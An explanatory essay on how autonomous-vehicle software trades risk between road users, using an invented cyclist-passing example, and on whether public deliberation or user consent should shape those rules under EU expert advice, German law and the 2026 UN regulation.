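# Public deliberation and user consent in setting ethical rules for autonomous vehicles

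## What does a tradeoff rule in an autonomous vehicle decide, and who is affected by it?

An autonomous vehicle (AV) is a vehicle whose software does all the driving in at least some conditions. AVs already carry paying passengers, and the robotaxi company Waymo had passed 200 million driverless miles by August 2026, according to its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026). Driving exposes other people to danger, and a driver can often lower the danger to one person only by raising it for another. Human drivers make this choice on the spot, mostly without noticing. In an AV, the choice depends on software that a company wrote or trained beforehand, and every vehicle running that software makes the same choice. A tradeoff rule is any rule, weight or limit that fixes how much risk the vehicle places on one person to spare another.

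People disagree about who should set these rules. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues, 2026) points out that the vehicle's designers mainly set them at present. Two proposals would change that. Under inclusive public deliberation, members of the public would study the question, debate it and advise on the rule. Under informed choice by the user, the person who buys or rides in the vehicle would know how it divides risk and would agree to that division or select another. Judging either proposal requires knowing roughly what the software does and where its design involves a value judgement.

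### How the software picks a path

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes the usual sequence of steps in autonomous driving. Cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) feed a model that works out what is on the road and where. The software then predicts what other road users will do and generates trajectories, which are paths with a speed at each point. A separate layer checks the proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic law, and blocks it if it risks a collision. The cycle repeats for as long as the vehicle moves.

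Every stage uses probabilities. *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* (Goodall, 2016) describes an AV that estimates a 90% chance that it has seen a pedestrian on the sidewalk, a 70% chance that she will run into the road, and a 98% chance that its blind spot is clear. Whether it should change lanes also depends on how bad each possible collision would be, which sensors can't measure, so someone has to assign those values.

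A Google patent that Goodall reproduces illustrates such figures. An AV has stopped behind a truck that hides the traffic light, and the software evaluates a move into the left lane. It multiplies the magnitude assigned to each bad event by the event's probability to produce a penalty. Hitting a pedestrian has a magnitude of 100,000 and a probability of 0.001%, so the penalty is 1. Colliding with an oncoming vehicle has a magnitude of 20,000 and a probability of 0.01%, so the penalty is 2. Losing the camera's current view has a magnitude of 10 and a probability of 10%, so the penalty is 1, the same as for hitting a pedestrian. Goodall warns that these numbers are only examples, but any system of this type needs such numbers. Krügel and Uhl (2024), in *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, note that the patents don't specify how the magnitudes should be set, or by whom. Better data could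 correct the probability of hitting a pedestrian but could not show that 100,000 is the right magnitude.

Research software makes the same choices in plainer view. Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Ethical Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles through Human Reasons-based Supervision*, built a planner for an AV behind a slow cyclist. It looks for the path with the lowest cost, where

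cost = w₁ × length + w₂ × smoothness + w₃ × obstacle clearance + w₄ × traffic rules

and each w is a weight that the designer picks. Three further scores, running from 0 to 1, stand for the interests of the cyclist, the driver and the road policymaker. The cyclist's score falls when the vehicle comes too near or follows too closely for too long, the driver's falls with time spent stuck behind the bicycle, and the policymaker's falls as the vehicle strays over the centre line. If a score drops below its threshold, the software plans again. The researchers took their variables from studies of what stresses cyclists and frustrates drivers. How far each score may sink before anything happens remains a choice, and a stricter threshold for the driver would favour earlier overtaking.

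Commercial systems contain fewer visible numbers of this kind. According to Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, Waymo, Tesla and the British company Wayve all now train large neural networks on driving data and rely much less on handwritten rules. Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, said one reason was that "codifying human values was really difficult". In remarks reported by the news site Teslarati, he wrote that "self-driving cars are constantly subject to mini-trolley problems", such as whether to dodge a puddle by briefly entering an empty oncoming lane, and that a system trained on human driving picks up human values.

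When a vehicle learns by copying human driving, someone still has to judge which driving to copy. *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles*, a 2020 report for the European Commission by Bonnefon, Černy and colleagues, traces part of the inequality in safety between cyclists and other road users to the way humans drive now. A system that copied this driving faithfully would reproduce that inequality. Waymo's training also uses rewards and penalties in simulation, along with an automated "critic" that assesses safety, legality, smoothness and braking comfort. Once such assessments feed back into training, the training trades comfort against safety at some rate, whether or not anybody wrote that rate down.

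A few tradeoff rules stay explicit. For example, Waymo designs its vehicles to leave at least three feet, and often more, when they pass a cyclist, and an observer could check this by measuring the gap.

Whose risk the software counts can change how much risk the AV and other road users each face. Tolksdorf and colleagues ran one planner through 683 simulated traffic scenarios with three settings, which minimised the AV's own risk, the risk to everyone else, or the average of the two. Compared with counting only the AV's own risk, averaging raised the AV's risk by 7.5 to 8.7% and cut the risk to each of the other road users by 8.4 to 22.3%. Counting only other people's risk gave the worst overall result because it put so much risk on the AV. The percentages will not carry over to a real street, because the simulated traffic did not react to the AV and the researchers set by hand how well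 other road users could predict it. But all three settings used the same planner and the same roads, so the differences came from whose risk the planner counted.

### Rare dilemmas and everyday driving

Public argument about AVs has mostly concerned dilemmas, situations in which the vehicle cannot avoid a crash and its behaviour determines who gets hurt. In a typical example from Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, a bicycle suddenly enters the lane and the AV must either hit it or swerve into oncoming traffic. Such dilemmas are modelled on the trolley problem, a philosophical thought experiment about diverting a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five.

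Everyday driving raises the same issue with lower stakes and far more often. Awad and colleagues (2018) say in *The Moral Machine experiment*, the best-known survey of crash dilemmas, that harm is more often possible than inevitable, and that AVs will then have to divide up the risk. They do this through their speed, the gap they leave, and their position in the lane. In an example Goodall takes from another Google patent, an AV in the middle lane of a freeway has a large truck on its left and a small car on its right. Since a crash with the small car would probably be less severe, the AV edges towards the car. On almost any given day, no crash results. Over millions of miles, though, one would expect truck drivers to have slightly fewer crashes than drivers of small cars, and risk will have passed from the truck drivers to the car drivers "without anyone's consent".

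These small choices matter because they are repeated. Human drivers make them case by case, but an AV's designers must fix the tradeoff for all vehicles at once, according to *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (Suryana, Calvert and colleagues, 2025). Driving cautiously doesn't always avoid the tradeoff. The researchers showed 18 AV specialists a scene in which an AV taking a passenger to an important meeting comes up behind a cyclist travelling at half its speed. Solid double yellow lines forbid overtaking, but the opposite lane is empty. Staying behind obeys the law, but it makes the passenger late and may leave the car following the cyclist too closely. The specialists consistently put safety first and were more flexible about the yellow lines.

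Dilemmas still have some use for testing rules. Suppose an AV must hit one of two motorcyclists, only one of whom wears a helmet. Goodall observes that under a rule of maximising safety, the AV would always hit the rider with the helmet, and many people would find that unfair. This flaw might never show up in ordinary traffic. The boundary between dilemmas and ordinary traffic is also blurred. Bonnefon and colleagues treat the dilemma as a limit case of risk management, partly because it is hard to say exactly when an AV has entered one.

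### An invented example: passing a cyclist

The following case and its numbers are invented. An AV comes up behind a cyclist on a long, narrow road. It can pass close to the cyclist, or it can pass wide, with its wheels near a ditch on the far side. The table gives the expected number of serious injuries per million passes.

| | Cyclist | Occupants of the AV | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close pass | 6 | 1 | 7 |
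| Wide pass | 3 | 5 | 8 |

Which pass is right depends on the rule:

- A rule that minimises total injuries picks the close pass, 7 against 8.
- A rule that protects the occupants also picks the close pass, 1 against 5.
- A rule that limits the worst risk to any individual picks the wide pass. Reading each column as the risk to one person, the highest figure is 5 for the wide pass and 6 for the close one.

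All sides here agree on the facts. A supporter of the lowest total can argue for the close pass because it injures the fewest people. But the cyclist suffers six of the seven injuries while posing little danger to anyone, which Krügel and Uhl mention as a possible reason to give cyclists extra room. The occupants can object to the wide pass because it multiplies their risk by five. Most people would regard minimising total injuries and protecting the customer as very different policies, but they produce identical driving on this road, so an observer could not tell which one the vehicle followed.

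For a single pass, these risks are negligible. But if a fleet makes ten million such passes in a year, close passing would seriously injure 60 cyclists and 10 occupants, and wide passing would seriously injure 30 cyclists and 50 occupants. The software's developers will have chosen between these two groups of injured people, possibly without ever seeing the choice in that form. Real cases are messier because oncoming drivers must also be counted, a designer might give some injuries extra weight, and estimated totals this close together could easily be in the wrong order.

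### Who bears the risk, and who gets a say

The people exposed to a risk may not be the ones who benefit from it or decide on it. In a privately driven car these roles overlap a good deal, since the driver has all three, but with an AV they are split among different people.

An AV's owner benefits from it and bears risk when riding in it. A passenger in somebody else's AV bears the same risk without having chosen the vehicle. A robotaxi rider chooses the trip and accepts the operator's terms, but may have no other way home late at night. The people outside the AV include other drivers, their passengers, and vulnerable road users, who have no vehicle body around them, such as pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. They may benefit if AVs crash less than human drivers do, but they have not bought an AV or ordered a ride in one.

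Of the people on this list, only owners and riders are routinely asked anything, and they are asked whether to buy the vehicle or accept the terms of service, not ordinarily about passing distances. Some writers would give the owner or passenger a personal ethics setting, while others want the state to require one setting in every vehicle. Companies listen to outsiders to some extent. Waymo lists feedback from riders and communities as one of the things that guide its improvements, and its blog describes rides by staff of the League of American Bicyclists. This contact is useful, but it gives cyclists no authority over passing distances. The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich, writing for general readers, argues that because these everyday questions concern everyone in a city or society, the city or society has to agree on the answers.

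### Four ways to ask

People who call for public involvement can mean quite different things by it.

An opinion survey records what a sample of people think, normally without them discussing it. Krügel and Uhl surveyed a representative sample of 1,807 people in Germany. Each participant saw a single picture of an AV between two other road users and moved it left or right with a slider. Less distance meant a higher chance of collision, and any collision would kill everyone involved. On average, people moved the AV away from the car with more passengers and towards the one with fewer, even when they had to imagine sitting in the AV themselves. Between a cyclist and a car with one occupant, they gave the cyclist slightly more room, but the difference fell just short of the usual standard of statistical significance. In the invented example, a survey would measure what percentage of people prefer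 the wide pass.

A consultation invites anyone to comment on a proposal, without selecting a sample of participants or organising a discussion. A transport ministry might publish a draft rule that AVs should minimise total injuries when they pass cyclists, then ask for written comments. Cycling groups and manufacturers would very likely respond, but most people who ride or drive on that road would not.

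In public deliberation, people outside government learn about an issue, exchange reasons and reach considered views meant to inform a decision. A few dozen residents might spend a weekend discussing the table above, question an engineer and a trauma surgeon, and argue over whether to accept one more injury in total to lower the worst individual risk. They could also reject both options and recommend that the AV slow down and wait for a wider stretch of road, a response that a survey offering only those two options could not record.

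Informed consent is permission that each person gives individually and voluntarily, understanding what it permits and being able to refuse. Before the trip, an AV's passenger could learn that wide passing raises the risk to people in the vehicle from 1 in a million to 5 in a million per pass, and could accept that or travel another way. The cyclist's risk doubles if the AV passes close, but the cyclist can't accept or refuse that risk beforehand because they learn of it only when the car is already alongside.

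## What have public bodies asked for, and what has the law already settled?

Several public bodies have advised governments on how AVs should divide risk, and most want the public to play some part. Governments can ignore this advice. There are fewer binding rules, and they prohibit some ways of dividing risk, such as ranking people by age, but mostly leave manufacturers to choose among the rest.

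The fullest official request for public deliberation is in the 2020 report for the European Commission by Bonnefon and colleagues.

### The European experts and their principle of deliberation

The Commission appointed the group, but its 14 members were independent experts in ethics, law, philosophy and AVs. They had no regulatory power, and their report carries a notice that the Commission does not necessarily share their views. They addressed their 20 recommendations to manufacturers, policymakers and researchers, and hoped that some would lead to regulation.

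The group held six formal meetings between June 2019 and June 2020. One was a stakeholder workshop where researchers, policymakers, associations and industry experts discussed a draft and could propose changes. The group's participation exercise went no further than that. This is understandable, since the group had a year to cover safety, data and responsibility, but it means that the best-known official call for public deliberation was not itself the result of public deliberation.

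The experts worked from eight principles. Seven are values: non-maleficence (not doing harm), beneficence, dignity, personal autonomy, responsibility, justice and solidarity. The eighth, inclusive deliberation, is a procedure for applying the others. The experts argue that nobody can apply such general principles mechanically from the top down, because people first have to work out what they mean in a particular setting. They add that the principles can conflict, and that deliberation lets every group in society be heard. They conclude that the design of AVs should both support and result from deliberation that includes the wider public.

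The invented example of the cyclist on the narrow road shows how the principles can conflict. The experts' definition of justice requires developers to reduce differences in exposure to harm between kinds of road user, which favours passing wide. Their definition of non-maleficence requires that an AV not increase anyone's risk compared with manual driving, which would count against passing wide if it made the occupants less safe than they would be in an ordinary car. Neither definition indicates how large a gain for the cyclist would justify a given loss for the occupants, so someone has to decide. This is a good argument for deciding openly and case by case, but a weaker one for having the public decide, since a parliament or an expert panel could also weigh the two principles. The experts' point about hearing every group is the only one that bears on whether the public should decide, and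 they give it a single sentence.

They also define public deliberation broadly, as any social or political process that engages people outside political and regulatory bodies in discussions or decisions. An online comment form might qualify. In a recommendation on discrimination in AV services, they more specifically suggest citizen forums, held in person and online, throughout a product's life. But the principle itself includes no method for choosing participants and doesn't require manufacturers to act on the participants' conclusions.

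### Recommendation 5: correcting unequal vulnerability

Recommendation 5 is the closest the experts come to proposing a tradeoff rule. Researchers would first use crash statistics to find out which kinds of road user suffer more harm than their time on the road would predict. In an invented example, cyclists account for 4% of the hours people spend on the road and 10% of the deaths, so their share of deaths is 2.5 times their share of exposure. If cars cause many of those deaths, policymakers could require manufacturers to show how their AVs will reduce that ratio. An AV might slow down when it detects a cyclist, or leave more room, even if this leaves less room for other people.

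Bonnefon and colleagues see this as correcting an existing inequality, not as placing a higher value on cyclists' safety. They would consider similar treatment for wheelchair users, for young children, whose movements are hard to predict, and for people with impaired vision, who may not notice a quiet electric car.

The recommendation applies only if the AV can recognise the group reliably and evidence shows that the group suffers disproportionate harm. Most importantly, protecting one group must not raise the total harm to any other group above its current baseline. Similarly, under Recommendation 1, no category of road user should face more risk from AVs than from conventional driving. This applies separately to every new model and software update, so a manufacturer could not use a good average across its fleet to justify a bad update. Nor could it offset extra injuries against lower emissions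 or lighter traffic.

These limits are looser than they look because they apply to the total harm to occupants. Suppose that human drivers pass close today and that, as in the invented example, a fleet that always passes wide adds 40 serious injuries to occupants a year. If the same AVs prevented 200 serious injuries to occupants in other situations, because software does not drink or fall asleep, occupants would suffer 160 fewer than today and the wide pass would be acceptable. If the AVs prevented only 30, occupants would suffer 10 more than today and the wide pass would break the rule.

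So the safer AVs are overall, the more ways there are to share the improvement without making any group worse off. Crash statistics can't determine how much of it should go to cyclists and how much to occupants. Measuring exposure also involves a choice. Cyclists travel slowly, so counting kilometres instead of hours would shrink their share of exposure and make their ratio look worse. The experts suggest the acceptability of such measures as a topic for research and inclusive deliberation, and it would give a group of citizens a definite question to decide.

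### Recommendation 6: dilemmas

The experts doubted that anyone could regulate exactly what an AV does in every unavoidable crash. The software may be very unsure how each option would turn out. It may also be unethical and unlawful to let a vehicle actively decide to hit a particular person. They therefore propose to judge the vehicle mainly by what it did beforehand. Its behaviour in a dilemma is acceptable by default if

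- it complied with the report's main ethical and legal principles throughout the sequence that led to the crash,
- it followed the principles of risk distribution in Recommendation 5, and
- no reasonable and practicable earlier action would have prevented the dilemma.

If an AV had to hit either a cyclist or an oncoming car, an investigator following Recommendation 6 would check whether the AV had been driving too fast or too close, and whether it had been distributing risk properly until then. The investigator would not ask whether it hit the right one. The experts add that manufacturers may need this approach to be confident enough to put their vehicles on the road.

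The software still acts in the last second, and what it does depends on how it weighs risks the rest of the time. If the experts are right, a public that wants a say in how cars handle dilemmas should seek a say in how they drive every day, since that will determine most of their behaviour in dilemmas.

Recommendation 6 does give the public a role. Researchers, policymakers and manufacturers are to reassure people about the approach and also engage them in inclusive deliberation about its possible implications. These two tasks fit together awkwardly, because a manufacturer trying to reassure people may not be very good at hearing their objections. The topic is also narrow, because people would discuss the consequences of an approach that the experts had already chosen. In *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*, the legal scholar Lando Kirchmair (2023) reads the report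 more generously, as stressing the need to involve the public in solving such dilemmas, but the wording of the recommendation supports the narrower reading.

The experts want companies to record and review what happens in dilemmas and other critical situations, use the results to update the software, and share data with safety agencies as far as privacy law allows. This could help any group that deliberates, because citizens could then discuss real cases.

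### Recommendation 15, and what the report leaves out

Taking part in public deliberation requires some understanding of the technology. Under Recommendation 15, policymakers should teach people of all ages about data, algorithms and AI, and foster active public engagement. Manufacturers should communicate clearly and help make public deliberation possible, and researchers should study what users will find difficult. Bonnefon and colleagues expect many people to struggle even with careful explanations, and some to have much less opportunity than others to learn what they need.

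Under the same recommendation, people should be able to question AV services, refuse to use them, or "negotiate" how they use them. This is about as close as the experts come to letting users shape how a vehicle behaves, but their discussion of it concerns privacy terms and explanations of algorithms. They also list personal autonomy as a principle but explain it as freedom of movement and protection from hidden marketing.

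The European experts' 20 recommendations do not include a crash setting that the user chooses. Recommendation 8, which calls for going beyond "take-it-or-leave-it" consent, concerns personal data and service agreements. This is easy to miss in the list of the report's main proposals that the French committee on digital ethics gave a year later. The committee put users' chance to select among consent options right after the distribution of risk in dilemmas, and did not mention what the consent was for. It may still be possible to argue from better consent for data to better consent for risk, but the European experts did not make that argument.

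### Advice from Germany, France, Britain and the United States

Four other bodies gave advice between 2016 and 2022. The German Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving reported in 2017. France's National Pilot Committee for Digital Ethics (CNPEN) adopted an opinion in April 2021, published in English as *Ethical Issues Regarding "Autonomous Vehicles"* (2021). Britain's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a government advisory body, wrote the UK Government's *Responsible Innovation in Self-Driving Vehicles* (2022). In the United States, the federal road safety agency published its *Federal Automated Vehicles Policy* in September 2016.

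| | Role for the public | Transparency | User's choice of tradeoff rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonnefon and colleagues | Deliberation, including on dilemmas | Explanations that users can understand | No recommendation |
| German Ethics Commission | Participation, in general terms | Public guidance on programming | No recommendation |
| CNPEN | Consultation on local deployment | Design open to users and certifiers | Certified driving modes only |
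| UK Government | Dialogue on who bears the risk; lay members on a committee | Published operating principles for each AV | No recommendation |
| US policy of 2016 | Input from drivers, passengers and vulnerable road users | Open development of algorithms | No recommendation |

The British advisers have the most developed plan for transparency. Every company seeking authorisation for an AV would write a "Safe and Ethical Operating Concept", a set of constraints on the vehicle's behaviour with an order of priority for when they conflict. It would cover unavoidable emergencies and the priority given to vulnerable road users, whom the vehicle must not treat unfairly. The company would have to show the regulator that the AV was designed to match the document, which would become public once the AV was authorised. But elsewhere in the paper, the advisers ask only for a published summary, which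 could easily leave out the order of priority.

Under this plan, companies would also have to submit a new safety report before changing priorities in a way that might shift risk between classes of road user. An update that switched a fleet from wide to close passing would probably require a report, but one that adjusted the vehicle's path to save energy would not. This matters because the public can't discuss a tradeoff rule, and users can't consent to it, if they don't know that it exists or that it has changed.

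After interviewing 32 experts, the British advisers proposed several ways for the public to be heard. A committee of experts and lay members would advise regulators on AV ethics and safety. The government would continue to commission public dialogue, including on how AVs distribute risks and benefits. Companies would consult local communities before a trial, and the results should influence things like its hours, locations and maximum speeds. In each case, the public would advise but not make the decision. Parliament has since passed the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which requires ministers to prepare a statement of safety principles.

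The American policy was voluntary guidance that included ethical considerations among 15 areas for manufacturers to cover in a safety assessment. It noted that an AV's programming can contain an ethical rule even if nobody intended one. It said companies should develop their methods for resolving conflicts between safety, mobility and legality openly, with input from regulators, drivers, passengers and vulnerable road users. Few official documents have been so specific about consulting people outside the vehicle. But the guidance that replaced it in September 2017, *Automated Driving Systems 2.0*, had only 12 areas and omitted ethics.

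Germany's Ethics Commission held that the public is entitled to information about the new technology. It wanted guidance on programming to be as transparent as possible and an independent body to review it. According to Bonnefon and colleagues, the commission and a later task force of EU member states also advised public participation in the development of AVs.

CNPEN is the only one of these bodies to deal directly with users' choice of how the vehicle drives. It wants users to be free to choose their destination, their route, and whether to drive manually. But it would not give them entirely free choice of driving style, such as sporty or economical, because that choice affects safety and traffic. It would allow only standardised and certified driving modes when the vehicle is in automated mode. If even a sporty mode needs certification, a mode that shifts crash risk from the owner to pedestrians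 presumably does too. A regulator could still allow personal ethics settings in theory, by certifying several modes with different tradeoff rules and letting the user pick one.

The French committee recommends a more limited role for the public. It calls for public consultation on service quality, the environment and jobs before a local authority deploys automated public transport. It also recommends consultation before private or shared AVs may drive in an area. Residents would comment on whether to have AVs, but would not be specifically invited to discuss how the vehicles should treat a cyclist.

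CNPEN discussed dilemmas and chose to make no recommendation. Its reason was that a vehicle is not a moral agent and only carries out what its designers programmed. It did list five possibilities, which could be combined:

- banning AVs from some areas
- giving them separate lanes
- having the software choose at random
- writing explicit rules into legislation
- not treating a dilemma as a special case in the software at all

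The last of these resembles the European experts' approach. Only explicit legislation would give elected representatives direct control over the outcome of a dilemma. A random choice is not entirely neutral, because someone has to set the probabilities.

### What German law fixes

Germany turned part of its Ethics Commission's advice into law. The transport minister appointed the commission in 2016. Its members included lawyers and philosophers, and Udo Di Fabio, a former constitutional judge, was the chair. The commission's rules became the basis of the Autonomous Driving Act of July 2021, which Kirchmair describes as the first attempt anywhere to regulate self-driving cars comprehensively.

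Under the Act, a vehicle with an autonomous driving function must have an accident-avoidance system that meets three requirements. It must be designed to avoid and reduce harm. If harm to one legally protected interest or another is unavoidable, the system must consider the importance of each and give human life the highest priority, for example by protecting a person over a parked car. If harm to one human life or another is unavoidable, the system must not weigh people by personal characteristics.

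A decree of June 2022 added a rule for cases where an AV can save its occupants' lives only by endangering the lives of other road users or bystanders. The AV must not treat protecting those people as less important than protecting its occupants. Kirchmair calls this the "Mercedes rule" because it responded to a statement by a Mercedes official.

The Act and the decree leave open whether the number of people matters. The Ethics Commission had proposed a ban on "offsetting" victims against one another, but the legislature neither adopted it nor required AVs to save the larger number.

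The commission itself admitted that it had not reached consensus on this and asked for more research. Some of its reasoning relied on a 2006 Federal Constitutional Court ruling on whether the state could shoot down a hijacked airliner. The court held that sacrificing innocent people to save others would reduce them to mere instruments. But the commission also noted that when engineers program a car, nobody knows who will be hurt. If the programming reduces every road user's risk equally, it serves the interests even of those it later harms. The commission refused to conclude that a vehicle may sacrifice one person to save several, but allowed that minimising the number of victims might be permissible when several lives are already in danger.

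The argument about unknown victims depends on the words "every" and "equally". In the invented narrow-road example, the cyclist suffers most of the injuries even when the total is minimised. Someone who always cycles and never rides in an AV therefore gains little from that rule. The argument would work better for people who spend time both in AVs and on the road outside them.

On the same road, the decree may change little in practice. Where lives are at stake, the decree forbids putting the occupants first, but the Act doesn't forbid minimising total injuries, and both rules lead to the close pass. A regulator would therefore have to examine the software or the manufacturer's documents to find a violation. The decree is also written for situations in which saving one life means endangering another, and it doesn't set a distance for ordinary overtaking.

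This leaves the German public plenty to decide in theory. Citizens could advise parliament on passing distances, or on how to share safety gains between cyclists and occupants. But their advice might conflict with the constitution if it took the number of victims into account. According to Kirchmair, most German legal scholars read the guarantee of human dignity as a strict ban on offsetting lives, while most people in surveys such as the Moral Machine experiment want the car to save the larger group. A German citizens' assembly that shared this preference could recommend a rule that parliament has no power to enact.

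Not all German lawyers agree. Eric Hilgendorf, who chaired the commission's working group on unavoidable harm, argues that saving many people cannot justify killing one, but that there is still a moral and legal duty to minimise deaths. Kirchmair adds that the right to life in the European Convention on Human Rights does not forbid programming that saves the greater number. He also thinks the hijacked plane is a misleading comparison, because shooting it down would certainly kill the passengers, whereas an AV usually compares probabilities of harm. He is surely right about everyday driving, where every manoeuvre puts someone at a little risk and a ban on trading risks would leave the vehicle unable to move.

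The German rules exclude the two user settings that people would probably worry about most: one that puts the owner's life above other people's, and one that sorts potential victims by age or sex. The decree would not by itself rule out a setting that gave extra protection to people outside the vehicle. Kirchmair opposes leaving any such decisions to companies or individuals. He wants them set by law in much more detail, because software needs numerical values, and a general instruction to reduce harm can produce many different outcomes.

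### What the UN regulation fixes

On 24 June 2026, a United Nations forum on vehicle standards adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving systems. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* explains that the forum voted twice on identical rules because the countries involved belong to two different treaties. More than half of the 62 parties to a 1958 agreement took part in the first vote, and they backed the rules unanimously. Under that agreement, a vehicle produced in one member country can be sold in the others without further checks. In the second vote, 13 countries, including the United States, China and Canada, added the rules to a 1998 agreement that has no such mutual recognition.

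The version under the 1958 agreement, UN Regulation No. 185, is not yet in force. The parties have six months to object from the date of the treaty notice, 30 July (United Nations, 2026). The regulation counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of them object, so it should take effect at the end of January 2027.

The rules mostly concern how a manufacturer proves that its system is safe. *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (Global Issues, 2026) lists audited safety management, credible testing, monitoring after deployment and stored data for oversight. Manufacturers must show that the system follows traffic rules and poses no unreasonable risk, and the system must drive at least as well as a competent human.

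The drafts set few fixed tests. Japan's representative explained when presenting them in March that they rely more on safety management, monitoring and the safety case, according to meeting records in *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), which hosts the forum. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough. The law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports that the January draft required the system not to cause a collision and to aim to mitigate any it couldn't avoid, but set no numerical performance requirements.

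A duty to mitigate a collision does not specify whose injuries to reduce when the vehicle can't protect everyone, and the comparison with a human driver doesn't help much. Competent drivers leave cyclists different amounts of room, and a manufacturer could probably defend either a close or a wide pass as what a competent driver would do. A proposed amendment to UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document* makes this freedom explicit. Manufacturers would explain how they determine and apply the "competent and careful" driver standard, and regulators would not presume that any one approach is better than the others. Two companies could therefore gain approval with different tradeoff rules, as long as each made a convincing case for overall safety.

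A country that wants its public to set a tradeoff rule still has some room to do so, most promisingly through traffic law. If citizens deliberated about passing distances and parliament wrote their answer into the highway code, both AVs and human drivers would have to follow it. Under the proposed guidance, manufacturers should also take account of national differences. Traffic law is a harder way to set the weights in a vehicle's software, particularly when another country has approved the vehicle. Governments can add detail to the UN rules in their own regulations. According to UNECE, China's representative told the UN working group in January 2026 that her country was doing so, though she did not mention tradeoff rules.

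A manufacturer offering personal ethics settings would presumably have to show that the vehicle posed no unreasonable risk in any setting. This requirement would exclude extreme settings but might allow mild ones, such as a choice between two safe passing distances.

The UN rules came from a forum of governments, carmakers and technology companies. The United States planned to publish the draft for public comment, which is consultation rather than deliberation. Outsiders sometimes raised ethical questions. An expert from Sentient Futures, a group concerned with animals and AI, proposed amending paragraph 2.21 to include animals in the definition of "other road user". UNECE records that the experts reviewed the proposal and noted that the draft already treated animals as relevant to how the vehicle operates. Although the question was raised as an amendment to the draft, most people could form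 a view on whether a dog counts as a road user without engineering training.

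## Why should the public have a say, and why is a survey not enough?

German law and the new UN rules leave most tradeoff rules to manufacturers. The four main arguments for giving the public a part in setting them are that people at risk should have some influence over the risk, that a society that disagrees about values needs a fair way to settle on a rule, that experts have no special authority over how to weigh one person against another, and that involvement may earn trust. These arguments call for different amounts of public influence. A good opinion poll might satisfy someone who cares only about trust, but it gives cyclists very little influence over the danger they face.

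### Influence over an imposed risk

AVs endanger people who never agreed to the risk. In *Autonomous Driving and Public Reason*, Brändle and Schmidt (2021) argue that because an AV can injure or kill its passengers and other road users, rules about AVs affect people's rights to life and bodily integrity. They conclude that a liberal democracy has to regulate AVs, and that citizens should be able to see the regulation as one they would have chosen themselves. For example, cyclists who helped set passing distances would have some control over the danger AVs pose to them.

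The people most at risk may be outvoted. Suppose that 90 of a town's 100 residents travel mainly by car and 10 mainly by bicycle. In a vote between close and wide passing, the majority could easily choose close passing, and the cyclists would then suffer six of every seven injuries. Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane (2021), in *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies*, recall John Stuart Mill's warning about "the tyranny of the majority". If cyclists have a right not to be treated this way, it shouldn't depend on how many of them there are.

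But rights can limit what the public may decide while leaving many decisions open. Under the European experts' baseline rule, no vote could make cyclists less safe than they are today, but the town would still have to decide how to share the safety gains from AVs. The argument from imposed risk applies here, though it supports giving people a voice in proportion to the danger they face, which a poll that counts every resident equally doesn't do.

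### Disagreement about values

Himmelreich argues in *Ethics of Technology needs more Political Philosophy* (2020) that neither moral theory nor social science can fully settle how AVs should behave, because people have to make this decision together. Someone driving their own car can follow their own convictions, but a rule for every AV also binds people whose convictions differ. Political philosophers use the term "reasonable pluralism" to describe how thoughtful people in a free society hold incompatible moral and religious views, and would still disagree after more thought. If no one can simply claim that their view is the right one, the rule needs a procedure that people on all sides can accept.

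Democracies already have such a procedure in parliamentary elections. Savulescu and colleagues accept that a law can be legitimate without popular support if the public elected the people who made it. A citizens' panel has no electoral mandate, and voters can't remove its members.

This is a good reason to leave the final decision to parliament, but a weaker reason to exclude the public until then. Parliaments have settled little so far. Germany's parliament, for example, left open whether an AV may consider the number of lives at stake. Lawmakers also learn almost nothing from elections about what voters think of passing distances, since hardly anyone chooses a party on that basis. Savulescu and colleagues add that a policy's match with public preferences is at least one reason for lawmakers to choose it.

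### What experts know

Engineers can estimate how much safer a wide pass makes the cyclist, but they can't work out from their training how much extra danger to the car's occupants that added safety is worth.

Moral philosophers disagree with one another, though they might seem better qualified than the public to set the rules. In the trolley problem, utilitarians, who judge actions by the total well-being they produce, would sacrifice one person to save five. Some philosophers who give more weight to duties think this is wrong. Savulescu and colleagues add that a strict egalitarian should presumably toss a coin, which gives all six people a 50% chance of survival. A government could therefore get the answer it wants by choosing which ethicist to consult. Philosophers' intuitions can also change with the wording of a case, and letting them decide risks what Savulescu and colleagues call "the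 tyranny of the unusual few".

People who work on AVs are divided too. In *All things equal*, a 2025 interview study of AV experts, a few favoured vehicles that protect their own occupants. One reasoned that human drivers are egoistic by nature and that AVs should behave as humans would.

Still, the public's moral views could be worse than the experts'. Savulescu and colleagues cite smaller trolley studies in which many people put compatriots before foreigners, and some discriminated by race, social class or disability. The philosopher John Harris dismissed the Moral Machine survey as "useless" and thought it outrageous that anyone might use sampled preferences to decide who lives.

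Harris's criticism is a good argument against turning survey answers directly into rules. It is a weaker one against a process in which participants must defend their views to each other and the law excludes some grounds for a decision from the start, as German law does with personal characteristics. Only experience with real groups can show whether these safeguards are enough.

### Trust

*The Moral Machine experiment* gives a more practical reason to consult the public. Even if ethicists agreed on how AVs should handle dilemmas, their work would be useless if citizens disliked the solution and refused to use AVs. If AVs are safer than human drivers, that refusal would lead to more deaths.

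An obvious weakness of this argument is that it supports anything that earns trust, including a clever advertising campaign. It also doesn't show that the trusted rule is good. Brändle and Schmidt report that Geoff Keeling made a similar objection to Himmelreich's earlier work. Keeling agreed that a rule needs social acceptance, but pointed out that if a society agreed to program AVs with immoral principles, there would be a moral reason to reject its decision.

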